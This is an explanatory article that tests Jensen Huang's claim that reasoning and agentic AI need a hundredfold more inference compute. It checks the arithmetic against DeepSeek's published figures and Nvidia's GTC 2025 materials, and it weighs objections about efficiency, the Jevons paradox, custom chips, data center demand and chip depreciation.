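# Jensen Huang's claim that reasoning and agentic AI need 100 times more inference compute

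## DeepSeek's cheap models and Nvidia's first reply, January and February 2025

In March 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that because of reasoning and agentic AI, the computation the industry needed was "easily 100 times more than we thought we needed this time last year", according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had released strong models at a low reported cost, and Huang was answering investors who had begun to suspect that AI would therefore need fewer chips than Nvidia hoped to sell.

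The 100-times figure is hard to assess because it can refer to the computation needed for one difficult request, for an average request, or for all AI use worldwide. If most requests are easy, computation could rise a hundredfold for difficult requests but much less for the average one. Total demand also depends on how many requests people make and how efficiently the models run.

### Tokens, training and inference

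A language model reads and produces tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Developers train the model by running a very large body of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing those numbers until the network predicts the next token well. This first and usually largest stage of training is called pretraining, and post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Training and inference both run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which Nvidia built its business. A developer pays for training once per model but pays for inference on every request.

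A model writes its answer one token at a time. It computes a next token, adds that token to the text, and runs again with everything written so far as its input. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes through the model. A common rule of thumb puts one pass at two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use, which gives

compute for an answer ≈ 2 × parameters in use × tokens generated.

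The formula leaves out the computation needed to read the request and the extra computation each token needs as the text gets longer. For a given model, ten times as many tokens therefore require roughly ten times as much computation ("compute" in the industry), or somewhat more.

ChatGPT launched in 2022 with a one-shot model, which starts answering immediately. A reasoning model first generates intermediate tokens, often thousands, in which it breaks the problem into steps, checks its results and backtracks when a step fails. Test-time scaling, which Nvidia also calls "long thinking", means using more compute at inference to get better answers. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, calling a model repeatedly and using tools such as a web browser. Each call generates its own tokens, so agentic AI can multiply the compute needed again.

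### What DeepSeek released, and what it cost

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 in December 2024. V3 is a one-shot model with 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design passes each token through only 37 billion of them. By the rule of thumb above, a token takes about 74 billion operations instead of the 1.3 trillion it would take to use the whole network.

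The training cost that later alarmed investors comes from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU hours on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China under US export controls. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. In the same passage, it warned that this total covers only the official training run and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments". In ablation experiments, engineers change or remove one component to learn what it contributes. Because the estimate is based on rental, it also leaves out the cost of buying the cluster of 2,048 GPUs.

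R1, the reasoning model, followed in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how it was made from the V3 base with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training rewards successful attempts. In a preliminary version, R1-Zero, accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's responses also grew longer, though nobody had set a target for their length. A later revision of the paper puts the cost of making R1 from the V3 base at 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price. That is about 5% of the hours used for V3, and it excludes both those hours and preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

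Many researchers doubted DeepSeek's figures at the time. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, cites Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who said he had information that DeepSeek had secretly obtained access to 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips. A later calculation supports the narrower claim about V3's final training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3's published size and predicts about 2.5 million GPU hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The predicted cost, $2.9 million, is about half the reported one because the calculation assumes a lower price for computation. The calculation does not show how much DeepSeek spent on experiments or how many chips it owned, so it does not test Wang's allegation.

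R1 was cheap to train, but it uses many tokens to answer a question. On problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, Guo and colleagues found that it generated an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem and solved 61.8% of the problems. GPT-4o, a one-shot model from OpenAI, generated 711 tokens, about a twelfth as many, and solved 24.7%. R1 used more than 18,000 tokens on the hardest problems, about 25 times GPT-4o's average, and fewer than 100 on a question like 1 + 1. Nobody outside OpenAI can convert these token ratios exactly into compute ratios, because the company has not published GPT-4o's size.

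The extra tokens also improved results, and using more compute at inference helped far more in a model that had learned to reason. When the researchers had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most frequent answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8%.

### The fall of 27 January

Investors focused mainly on the cost of training. Nvidia had reached a market value of about $3 trillion on the expectation that AI companies would keep buying ever larger clusters of its chips. Kahn's example is Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's xAI has in Tennessee. DeepSeek reported that it had trained a rival to the leading American models on about 2,000 weaker chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* compares V3's training time with the roughly 30.8 million GPU hours that Meta had needed for the largest Llama 3 model, 11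 times as many. If everyone could do what DeepSeek had done, the large chip orders looked unnecessary. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that if DeepSeek really had the better product, it "could mean less demand for chips", as well as fewer power plants and large data centers.

On Monday, 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $589 billion of market value. According to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore, this was the largest one-day loss in US stock market history up to then, more than twice the previous record of about $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell more than 10%.

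The investors' argument needs two assumptions. One is that AI companies would pocket the savings from cheaper training instead of spending them on better models or wider use; several executives disputed this the same day, on the ground that cheaper AI raises total use. The other is that training would remain the main reason to buy chips, and here R1 was an awkward piece of evidence for the pessimists, since it got its results partly by doing more work after training. Kahn pointed out that speed matters as well. A reasoning model on weak hardware might take an hour over a question that a bank of GPUs could answer in seconds, and many businesses will not wait an hour. (The illustration in the article, R1 on a laptop, fits only the small models that DeepSeek derived from R1. The full model is far too large.)

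### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia made the point about inference on the day its shares fell. TechRadar's *Nvidia calls DeepSeek an 'excellent AI advancement'* quotes a company statement that praised DeepSeek's work as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling" and added, "Inference requires significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs and high-performance networking." Nvidia did not say how many GPUs. *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* (Nellis, 2025) reports that the company also argued DeepSeek's own services would need more Nvidia chips to meet demand. It notes that DeepSeek was struggling that Monday to accommodate an influx of new users. The overload shows only that demand had exceeded one company's capacity, and TechRadar also mentions a reported attack on the site. Still, the episode concerned the cost of running models, which the market had largely ignored.

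The statement also referred to "three scaling laws", which Nvidia explained in February in a blog article by Briski, *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*. A scaling law is an observed pattern in which AI performance improves fairly predictably as developers add resources. Briski distinguishes the three laws by the stage at which developers add those resources.

- **Pretraining scaling** is the original law. Larger models, more data and more compute in the first stage of training give better models.
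- **Post-training scaling** covers the refinement of a finished base model. Briski estimates that developing the whole family of models derived from one base could take around 30 times the compute of pretraining the base itself.
- **Test-time scaling** applies at inference, where a model gives better answers to complex questions if it can work on them for longer.

The estimate of 30 times covers the combined work of everyone who adapts a popular open model, perhaps thousands of developers, not the post-training of a single model. R1's post-training cost about a twentieth as much as V3.

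Briski gives the figure of 100 in discussing test-time scaling. A reasoning model that writes intricate software may work for minutes or hours, and such work "can easily require over 100x compute for challenging queries" compared with a single inference pass on a traditional model. The figure applies only to challenging queries, and Briski says they can require that much, not that they always do. Briski adds that a traditional model would be highly unlikely to get such a problem right in one attempt, so the comparison is between a quick answer that probably fails and one that uses far more compute and may succeed. "A single inference pass" must also mean a complete one-shot answer, since strictly one pass yields one token, and any answer of 100 tokens would then meet the description.

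Briski cites no measurement for the figure, but DeepSeek's data allow a rough check. One R1 attempt at a competition problem used about 12 times as many tokens as a GPT-4o answer. The 32,768 tokens that DeepSeek allowed R1 per answer in its benchmark tests would be 46 times as many, so a single attempt falls short of 100 times even at the limit. Eight average attempts at the same problem, with a vote among the results, would use about 99 times as many, and Briski lists sampling with majority voting as one of the methods of test-time scaling. "Over 100x" is therefore a reasonable description, at least in tokens, for a hard problem on which a user is willing to spend freely. Briski concludes that enterprises "need to scale their accelerated computing resources", but that depends on how common such problems are, and the article has no data on this.

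Huang's first public comments appeared later that month. *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (Nolan, 2025) reported on an interview Huang had recorded for DDN, an Nvidia partner. Huang said investors had assumed that "the world was pretraining and then inference", and that "that paradigm is wrong". He said it left out the stage in between, where developers teach a model to reason. He called this stage the next frontier for scaling and said it still required a huge amount of compute. Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their losses by 21 February, when the report was published.

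On 26 February Nvidia presented its first quarterly results since its shares fell. *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts 'extraordinary' Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings* (McKenna, 2025) reported record revenue of $130.5 billion for the year and $11 billion in quarterly sales of Blackwell, the newest generation of chips. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together planned to invest as much as $320 billion in AI and data centers. These figures show that the largest buyers did not share the investors' alarm. But they are poor evidence for any particular multiple of compute, because companies order chips for training and expected growth as well as for reasoning.

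On the call with analysts, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that reasoning AI "can require" 100 times more compute per task than one-shot inference. This is close to Briski's version and allows for tasks that need much less. Huang said that the inference compute needed was "already" 100 times that of the early one-shot models, and that later models might need thousands or even millions of times more. Because he left out both "can" and "per task", a listener could fairly take his claim to be about inference in general. DeepSeek's figures do not support the claim in that sense. Even on competition mathematics, which is much harder than what most people ask a chatbot, R1 used 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o on average.

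The same evening Huang made an even broader claim on the television channel CNBC. NBC DFW's *Nvidia CEO Huang says AI has to do '100 times more' computation* reports his forecast that next-generation AI will need 100 times more compute than older models. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang* quotes him as saying that the computation for the reasoning process "is 100 times more than what we used to do". The report's examples of reasoning models are R1, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4, but GPT-4 is a one-shot model from 2023 and belongs with the older models. The mistake, which may have been Huang's or the reporter's, blurred the distinction between old and new models. Three weeks later, at GTC, Huang compared the compute needed with what the industry had expected to need, rather than with what older models had used, and this time he gave a derivation.

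## The argument at GTC in March 2025 and its arithmetic

Huang gives his main speech of the year at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. On 18 March 2025 he spoke in San Jose for about two hours without a script. In the first twenty minutes, he argued that reasoning and agentic AI need 100 times more computation.

### From reasoning to a trillion dollars

Huang began by saying that over the past year "almost the entire world got it wrong" about AI's need for computation, according to Rev's transcript. He then said that AI needs 100 times more computation than "we thought we needed". Nobody can check that comparison, because he did not name a forecast from the year before, by Nvidia or anyone else. It is also a stronger claim than his February comparison with older models, because anyone forecasting in March 2024 would have expected some growth, and 100 times their forecast would be more than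 100 times what the older models used.

Huang attributed the increase to the intermediate tokens that reasoning models generate. A model may try several approaches and keep the best, or solve a problem in different ways to see whether the answers agree. He said this results in "easily 100 times more" tokens.

Training needs more tokens too, because in reinforcement learning, the method behind R1, every attempt at a problem consists of tokens. Huang spoke of hundreds of topics, millions of examples, hundreds of attempts at each and tens of thousands of tokens per attempt. An Nvidia slide that @_ksasaki (2025), in *GTC 2025 AI*, presented in Japan three weeks later has the full calculation:

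100 topics × 1 million questions × 100 answers × 10,000 tokens = 100 trillion tokens.

According to the slide, this is seven times the amount of text on which Meta pretrained Llama 3. All four inputs are round numbers, and DeepSeek needed far fewer tokens for R1. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one. At that rate, the GPU hours that DeepSeek reported for R1 would have been enough to generate about 2.5 trillion tokens. Other developers may train for much longer, but Huang cited no examples.

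As evidence of demand, Huang showed what the four largest US cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) were buying. The slides list 1.3 million GPUs from the older Hopper generation for 2024 and 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs for 2025 "so far" (Nvidia, 2025). Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, which Nvidia counted as separate GPUs, so the 3.6 million GPUs are 1.8 million chips. The next day, Huang confirmed to financial analysts that the Blackwell figure was for orders, and said he had shown the chart to answer rumors that cloud companies were cutting back (*NVIDIA at GTC Financial Analyst Q&A*, 2025). The figures do contradict those rumors, but 2.8 times as many GPUs, or 1.4 times as many chips, is far from a hundredfold increase, even though each Blackwell chip does more work.

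Finally, Huang cited a projection by the research firm Dell'Oro that the world's capital spending on data centers would pass $1 trillion by 2028, and said he was fairly certain spending would reach that level very soon. At the analysts' meeting, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research pointed out that the projection implies growth of only about 20% a year, which doubles spending in roughly four years. Huang replied that forecasters had not counted the specialized data centers he calls AI factories. If spending only doubles, the cost of computation must fall about 50-fold for the world to buy 100 times as much, so the argument also depends on how much better the new chips are.

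Investors were unimpressed. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia CEO Huang says chipmaker well positioned for shift in AI*.

### Two ways to reach 100

Huang derived his figure in two ways. A reasoning model might generate 100 times as many tokens. Or it might generate ten times as many, and the computer would have to run ten times faster so that users did not lose patience. He said that "10 times tokens, 10 times faster" makes 100 times the computation.

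This multiplication counts the same increase twice. Suppose an older model answers in 500 tokens at 25 tokens a second, which takes 20 seconds. A reasoning model that needs 5,000 tokens must generate 250 a second to finish in the same time. The speed has risen tenfold because there are ten times as many tokens, and the chips have done ten times the arithmetic. If the user wanted the long answer in two seconds, the chips would have to work 100 times as fast as they did for the older model, but only for a tenth of the time, and would then be free for other users.

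Speed can still add a factor of its own, because chips get less done in total when they serve each user faster. This results from the way data centers share chips among users.

### Batching and the cost of speed

To generate a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the memory speed of Nvidia's B300 chip as 8 terabytes a second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The chip needs about nine thousandths of a second to read it once, so it can generate at most about 115 tokens a second for a single user, and its arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time.

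Batching fills the idle time by serving many requests together. With 50 users in a batch, one reading of the parameters yields 50 tokens, one for each user, and throughput (the total number of tokens per second) rises almost fiftyfold. But larger batches slow everyone down, because the chip also has to read the intermediate results it stores for each user's text, and eventually the arithmetic becomes the limit. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares the choice to taking a bus, which carries many people cheaply but slowly, or a race car, which carries one or two people fast at a much higher cost per passenger.

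Huang gave figures for Hopper chips in a data center that draws one megawatt. With very large batches, the data center produces about 2.5 million tokens a second for customers willing to wait a long time. If each user receives 100 tokens a second, the total falls to about 100,000, enough for 1,000 users at once. A token from the fast service therefore takes 25 times as much chip time.

This partly supports the second derivation. If a company had to generate ten times as many tokens and each took ten times as much chip time, it would need 100 times as many chips. The Hopper figures show that such an increase in chip time per token is possible. They do not show that making service ten times faster causes it, because Huang did not say how fast each user receives tokens in the high-volume case. Even if chip time rose a hundredfold, the number of calculations would rise only tenfold. Chips that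 processed small batches more efficiently would reduce the increase in chip time.

The fast service also has to justify a higher price. If both services charge the same per token, a megawatt earns 25 times as much from the slow one. At the price Huang used, $10 per million tokens, that is $25 a second from the slow service and $1 from the fast one. (He misstated the slow service's figure as "25 million per second.") He expects customers to pay more for a smarter model that answers quickly. He told the analysts that Nvidia used to think 20 tokens a second was enough for a chatbot, because people cannot read faster than that. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, mostly as intermediate work, and the user has to wait until it finishes.

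That is a good reason for speed in a conversation, but a weaker one for an agent that works in the background. In the keynote, Huang described an AI system that read 94 websites to research a question. Much of the work in such a task is reading, or "prefill". Chips can process many tokens of existing text in parallel, so fetching the parameters slows them much less than when they generate text.

At the analysts' meeting Huang also changed how he derived the figure. He now said that reasoning takes "at least a hundred times" as many tokens, "nearly all the time", and that the need for speed adds to this. In the same answer he admitted that the question was too complicated for one number, but said that people love simple answers. The example he had shown on stage the day before had a much lower ratio.

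### The wedding table

In Nvidia's demonstration, two models had to seat guests at a wedding, taking account of traditions, camera angles and family feuds. The older model answered in 439 tokens and made mistakes. R1 tried different arrangements, checked its work and got the answer right. Huang said this took about 8,600 tokens, while BigDATAwire's *Nvidia Preps for 100x Surge in Inference Workloads* (2025) reports 8,290. Either way, R1 used about 20 times as many tokens as the older model. One puzzle chosen by Nvidia cannot establish an average, but the result is not far from DeepSeek's own tests, in which R1 used 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o on competition mathematics.

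Another slide that @_ksasaki presented does reach 100, because it uses a shorter answer for the older model. It compares 100 tokens for a model that relies on stored knowledge with about 10,000 for one that reasons, and labels the result "100X cost". The older model used 439 tokens in the wedding demonstration, and 10,000 is about 23 times that.

Nvidia also gave a much higher ratio for compute. Patel, Xie and Nishball report Nvidia's figures as 20 times the tokens and 150 times the compute. *Keynote*, a set of notes on the speech from the French research institute IN2P3, gives the same figures. Neither source explains how Nvidia calculated the 150. Together, the two ratios imply that each of R1's tokens took 7.5 times as much compute as a token from the older model.

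The arithmetic does not bear this out. Late in the speech Huang identified the older model as Llama 3 (BigDATAwire names ChatGPT instead). He did not give its size, but he told the analysts that people mostly run the version with 70 billion parameters. If Nvidia used that version, all 70 billion parameters took part in producing each token. R1, like V3, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. At two operations per parameter, the totals are

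Llama 3: 439 tokens × 140 billion operations ≈ 61 trillion operations

R1: 8,600 tokens × 74 billion operations ≈ 636 trillion operations.

So R1 did only about ten times the arithmetic, although it generated 20 times the tokens. It would have done less than twice as much arithmetic as the largest Llama 3, which has about 400 billion parameters. R1's longer text adds some work that this formula omits, but not nearly enough to reach 150 times.

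Memory traffic gives a higher ratio. In a large batch, different users' tokens use different parts of R1, so the chips read almost the whole network at every step, instead of only the parts a single user's token needs. That is nearly ten times as much data as they would read for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. With batches of the same size, 20 times as many tokens would then cause about 190 times as much memory traffic. Serving users faster, in smaller batches, would raise the chip time further. Nvidia's 150 is therefore believable as a ratio of memory traffic or chip time under some conditions, but not as a ratio of arithmetic.

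### Lockwood's criticism and the gain from new chips

The best-known technical objection from the audience is in *GTC 2025 recap*, where Glenn Lockwood (2025), who works on large computing systems, called the two factors of ten "completely made up". That criticism is fair for the speed factor, for which Huang offered no measurement, but too harsh for the token factor, since the wedding demonstration and DeepSeek's tests both gave factors above ten.

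Lockwood also objected to how Nvidia measured its new chips. Huang had said that Blackwell was 25 times as good as Hopper at equal power, and 40 times as good for reasoning. Both numbers came from simulations. The first used prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 2,000, and the second used R1 with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. Nvidia plotted each as a curve, with throughput per megawatt on one axis and speed per user on the other, and Huang told the audience that the goal was to maximize "the product of X and Y". Lockwood replied that multiplying one rate by another produces a "goofy metric" that overstates the gain in throughput.

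Nvidia's documents support this reading. For a 100-megawatt data center, the keynote slides list a "productivity" of 300 million with Hopper and 12,000 million with Blackwell, and Huang read the Hopper figure out as tokens per second. But the matching chart stops at 1 million tokens per second per megawatt, or 100 million for the whole data center. Both figures are too high to be throughput, but they make sense if Nvidia multiplied throughput by per-user speed. In an article on its developer site, Nvidia explicitly does this for Blackwell Ultra, the next version of the chip, multiplying ten times the speed per user by five times the throughput per megawatt to get "50x" the output.

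A data center that switched to Blackwell Ultra on those terms would produce five times as many tokens, and each user would receive them ten times faster. The gain in throughput alone depends on the per-user speed at which the chips are compared. Lockwood read about 2 million tokens per second per megawatt for Hopper and 9.2 million for Blackwell from the keynote chart at the same per-user speed, a gain of 4.6 times. At higher speeds, Hopper's throughput collapses and the gap widens. When Patel, Quilici and Shan ran DeepSeek's model on real machines in early 2026, Blackwell performed up to 55 times as well as Hopper at 75 tokens per second per user. Lockwood was right about how Nvidia had calculated its figure, but for fast service the chips turned out to be at least as good as Huang had said.

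On the last slide of the keynote, Nvidia put "Reasoning 100X One-Shot" directly above "Blackwell 40X Hopper". The two figures can be compared only if both include speed or both exclude it. Suppose reasoning needs ten times the tokens at ten times the speed, and Blackwell Ultra delivers five times the tokens per megawatt at ten times the speed. The same number of requests then needs twice as much power, whether one divides 100 by 50 (including speed) or 10 by 5 (excluding it). Dividing 100 by 5 would wrongly give 20, because only the 100 includes speed.

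### Three meanings of "100 times"

Leaving training aside, the three things that the figure of 100 can refer to (one hard task, the average task and total demand) are related by

total compute = requests × tokens per request × compute per token.

A request here means one task from a user, so its tokens include those from every call an agent makes to a model. Compute per token depends on the model's size and, if measured in chip time, on how fast tokens are served.

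The claim is modest when applied to a single hard task. Nvidia repeats Briski's point in its article on Blackwell Ultra that very complex tasks can require 100 times the compute, and a few examples are enough to show this.

A claim about the average task, such as "Reasoning 100X One-Shot" or Huang's "nearly all the time", needs data on what people ask. If one request in ten takes 100 times as many tokens and the rest are unchanged, the average rises about elevenfold; if one request in 100 does, the average roughly doubles. On slides from April 2026, Nvidia (2026) still promises "100x more thinking tokens" but lists larger models, longer prompts and agents as separate causes of growth, so the 100 there covers only part of the increase.

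Total demand matters most to a company that sells chips. Huang's comparison with what "we thought we needed" was about the total, and Nvidia (2025) wrote in its annual letter to shareholders that reasoning would drive a hundredfold increase in computing demand. Demand can rise that much even if the average request grows far less, because people may also make more requests. If the average request takes 11 times as many tokens and people make 10 times as many requests, total compute rises 110-fold. If better models and software also cut the compute per token to a tenth, total compute rises only 11-fold.

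## Objections to the claim and the replies to them

Most critics of the claim accepted that reasoning models generate many more tokens, but doubted that this would require buying many more chips, or that the chips would be bought from Nvidia.

### Cheaper tokens

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) raised an objection based on efficiency in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, written on the day Nvidia's shares fell. He wrote that DeepSeek's V3 was around 45 times as efficient to train as its competition, which was "bad news if you are selling GPUs", and that DeepSeek charged a 27th of OpenAI's price for a reasoning model of similar quality. Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency, since OpenAI may have taken a larger profit. But if each token needs far less hardware, longer answers would not necessarily require more chips.

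On Nvidia's February 2025 earnings call, Kress gave the figure of 100 times more compute per task and also said that the company had cut the cost of inference 200-fold in two years. She did not define cost, but if she meant cost per token, a task that uses 100 times as many tokens would cost half as much as a one-shot answer did two years earlier.

The same arithmetic works for electricity. Suppose a service handles the same number of requests as before but generates 100 times as many tokens, on new hardware that produces 25 times as many tokens per megawatt:

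100 times the tokens ÷ 25 times the tokens per megawatt = 4 times the power.

Huang claimed that Blackwell delivers 25 times as much output for the same power. Lockwood read a gain of 4.6 times from Nvidia's chart, and at that rate a service that needs 100 times the compute would need about 22 times the power. If reasoning takes only 12 times as many tokens, as in DeepSeek's tests on competition mathematics, Huang's figure implies that the service would need about half the power it used before. Improvements in Nvidia's chips also reduce the number of chips needed to produce a given number of tokens.

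DeepSeek showed how cheap reasoning could be when it published a day's serving costs in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*, DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours. They ran on an average of 227 machines with eight H800 chips each, which would cost $87,072 a day to rent at $2 per chip per hour. DeepSeek's app had recently topped Apple's download chart, yet the service ran on about 1,800 chips, fewer than the 2,048 DeepSeek had used to train V3.

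If the whole cost is assigned to the generated tokens, a million tokens cost about 52 cents. R1's average attempt at a competition problem then costs less than half a cent, and an answer 100 times as long as GPT-4o's costs less than four cents. But DeepSeek's service generated only 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, so R1's average attempt would take about seven minutes. DeepSeek's costs are therefore weak evidence of what the fast service Huang had in mind would cost.

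### The Jevons reply

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, replied on 27 January with a post that said "Jevons paradox strikes again!" (Fortune, 2025). He predicted in the same post that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible (quoted in Digitopoly, *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, 2025). The British economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines raised coal consumption because they made steam power worth using in more places.

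The effect is not automatic. Spending on AI changes by

growth in use ÷ fall in price,

so it rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price falls to a 27th and use grows 20-fold, spending drops by about a quarter. If use grows 50-fold, spending nearly doubles. For the number of chips, the comparison is between growth in tokens and growth in tokens per chip.

If a 200-fold fall in cost were passed on in full to customers, use would have to grow more than 200-fold for spending to rise. That growth could come from longer answers as well as more requests. If the average request took 12 times as many tokens, people would have to make about 17 times as many requests to keep spending level. Nadella gave no figures for either factor. The reply also supports only the claim about total demand, not the one about the average task.

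DeepSeek later raised its prices by 2.3 to 4.5 times, in late summer 2026, and customer demand held, according to the research firm Sacra. If price mattered as much as the Jevons argument requires, use should have fallen sharply. One company's experience over a few months cannot settle the matter, especially when models are improving, but it suggests that better models may be contributing more to the growth in AI use than low token prices are.

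### Competition from custom chips

Willison's post recommended "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", an essay by Jeffrey Emanuel, who has a background in computer science and investment analysis. To short a stock is to bet that its price will fall. Emanuel argued that even if demand for AI computing grew, customers could turn to other chips.

In Willison's summary, Emanuel traces Nvidia's lead to four advantages: good Linux drivers, the CUDA platform that most AI developers use to write their programs, fast connections between chips, and profits that pay for more research. Rivals were challenging all four. Newer programming tools such as Triton and JAX make it easier to run the same program on different makers' chips, and language models can help translate the code. Cerebras makes enormous chips, so more of the work can be done on a single chip. Nvidia's profit margins, 75% to 90% on some products,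 also give its largest customers a reason to replace it. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple all had their own chip projects.

Nvidia's margins mean that a custom chip can save a customer money without being as good as Nvidia's. At a margin of 75%, a chip that sells for $100 costs Nvidia $25 to make. A customer that could build its own for $40, including design costs, would save money even if the chip did only half as much work. The shift from training to inference may also help such customers, because a company that serves one finished model to millions of people can adapt it to a new chip once, while researchers who train models keep changing their programs.

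On the February 2025 call, Huang answered that Nvidia's chips run every kind of AI model and are available in every cloud. He said that writing the software for a new chip is very hard, and that companies design many chips they never deploy. His best argument was that a data center has a fixed supply of electricity, so a chip that does four times as much work per watt brings in four times as much revenue. This is a good answer to the $40 chip as long as electricity limits the data center more than money does, because a chip that did half the work per watt would halve the revenue. The argument doesn't apply to a custom chip that matches Nvidia's efficiency.

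In Paris that June, Huang went further, saying that companies start many custom chips but cancel most of them, since there is no point in building one that is worse than "the one you can buy" (Wccftech, 2025). When an analyst raised the subject again after Nvidia's deal with the AI company Anthropic, Huang said that few teams in the world are extraordinary at building such complicated things, according to Wccftech. But Google and Amazon already run their own chips on a large scale, and a few successes among the biggest buyers would be enough to hurt Nvidia, even if both remarks are true of the typical project.

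Sales figures from early 2026 partly support both sides. ARPU's *The Wrong Nvidia Moat* reports that quarterly AI revenue at Broadcom, which helps Google and Meta make custom chips, rose 106% in a year to $8.4 billion. Nvidia's data center revenue in its quarter to January rose 75% to $62.3 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Wall Street Analyst Warns Hyperscaler Custom Chips Pose ‘Significant Risk’* (2026). Broadcom grew faster, but Nvidia added about six times as many dollars. The analyst, Jay Goldberg, based his warning on the size and wealth of the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers. ARPU calls their position "transitional dependence", meaning that they spend tens of billions of dollars a year with a supplier they are trying to stop depending on.

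Even if Goldberg and Emanuel are right, the world may need as much computation as Huang says. If the market grew tenfold while Nvidia's share fell from 90% to 60%, Nvidia would still sell nearly seven times as much. Custom chips are a bigger threat to Nvidia's profits and share price than to Huang's claim about compute.

### Building ahead of demand

Doubts about demand itself centered on Microsoft. On 21 February 2025 the brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of data center capacity in the United States. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) adds that Microsoft had also let agreements for more than a gigawatt on larger sites expire. The TD Cowen analysts, who based their report on inquiries with suppliers, thought Microsoft might have more capacity than it needed, but stressed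 that this was only their interpretation. Three days later they suggested instead that OpenAI was moving work to other partners, including Oracle, which left total demand for leased data centers unchanged.

Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas but would keep growing everywhere, and that it still planned to spend more than $80 billion that fiscal year. DCD (2025) reported that Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, called the cancellations "business as usual" for a company of that size.

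In a second note on 26 March, TD Cowen estimated that the abandoned projects totalled two gigawatts and said they indicated an oversupply relative to Microsoft's current demand forecast. But the analysts also found that other companies wanted the space. According to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, Google took over capacity abroad and Meta in the United States. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the industry had overestimated its needs, though it is decent evidence that Microsoft had.

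Joe Tsai, the chair of the Chinese company Alibaba, made a broader criticism a week after Huang's keynote. *Alibaba’s chair issues ‘bubble’ warning about U.S. AI investments* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Tsai was "astounded" by the sums under discussion in the United States. According to DCD, he saw "the beginning of some kind of bubble" because companies were investing ahead of current demand, based on much larger projections. Alibaba itself planned to spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

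Companies have to build some data centers ahead of demand, because the centers take years to plan and connect to the grid. Whether they are building too many depends on the accuracy of projections such as Huang's hundredfold increase. The orders Huang showed at GTC do not refute Tsai's objection, because they reflect the same expectations that Tsai thought excessive.

### How long a chip keeps its value

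In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 US housing collapse, shifted the dispute to accounting. A company that buys a chip for $30,000 spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation, instead of subtracting the whole price from the first year's profit. The annual charge is $10,000 over three years or $5,000 over six. The company spends the same cash either way, but the longer schedule makes its early profits look higher.

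Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, reports that Burry calculated this would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. If Burry is right, AI computing is less profitable than it looks, and companies may buy fewer chips once the understated costs reduce their reported profits.

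The companies had lengthened their depreciation schedules. According to figures quoted by DSHR (2025), a technology blog, Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, Alphabet did the same in 2023, Amazon and Oracle went from five to six in 2024, and Meta went from five to five and a half in January 2025. Amazon then returned to five years for some equipment, at a cost of $700 million in operating profit for 2025. Microsoft made its change before ChatGPT appeared, so the wish to hide the cost of AI chips cannot explain all of these changes. The five companies would remain very profitable even on a three-year schedule, which *The Economist*, cited by Roytburg, estimated would cut their combined annual pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8%.

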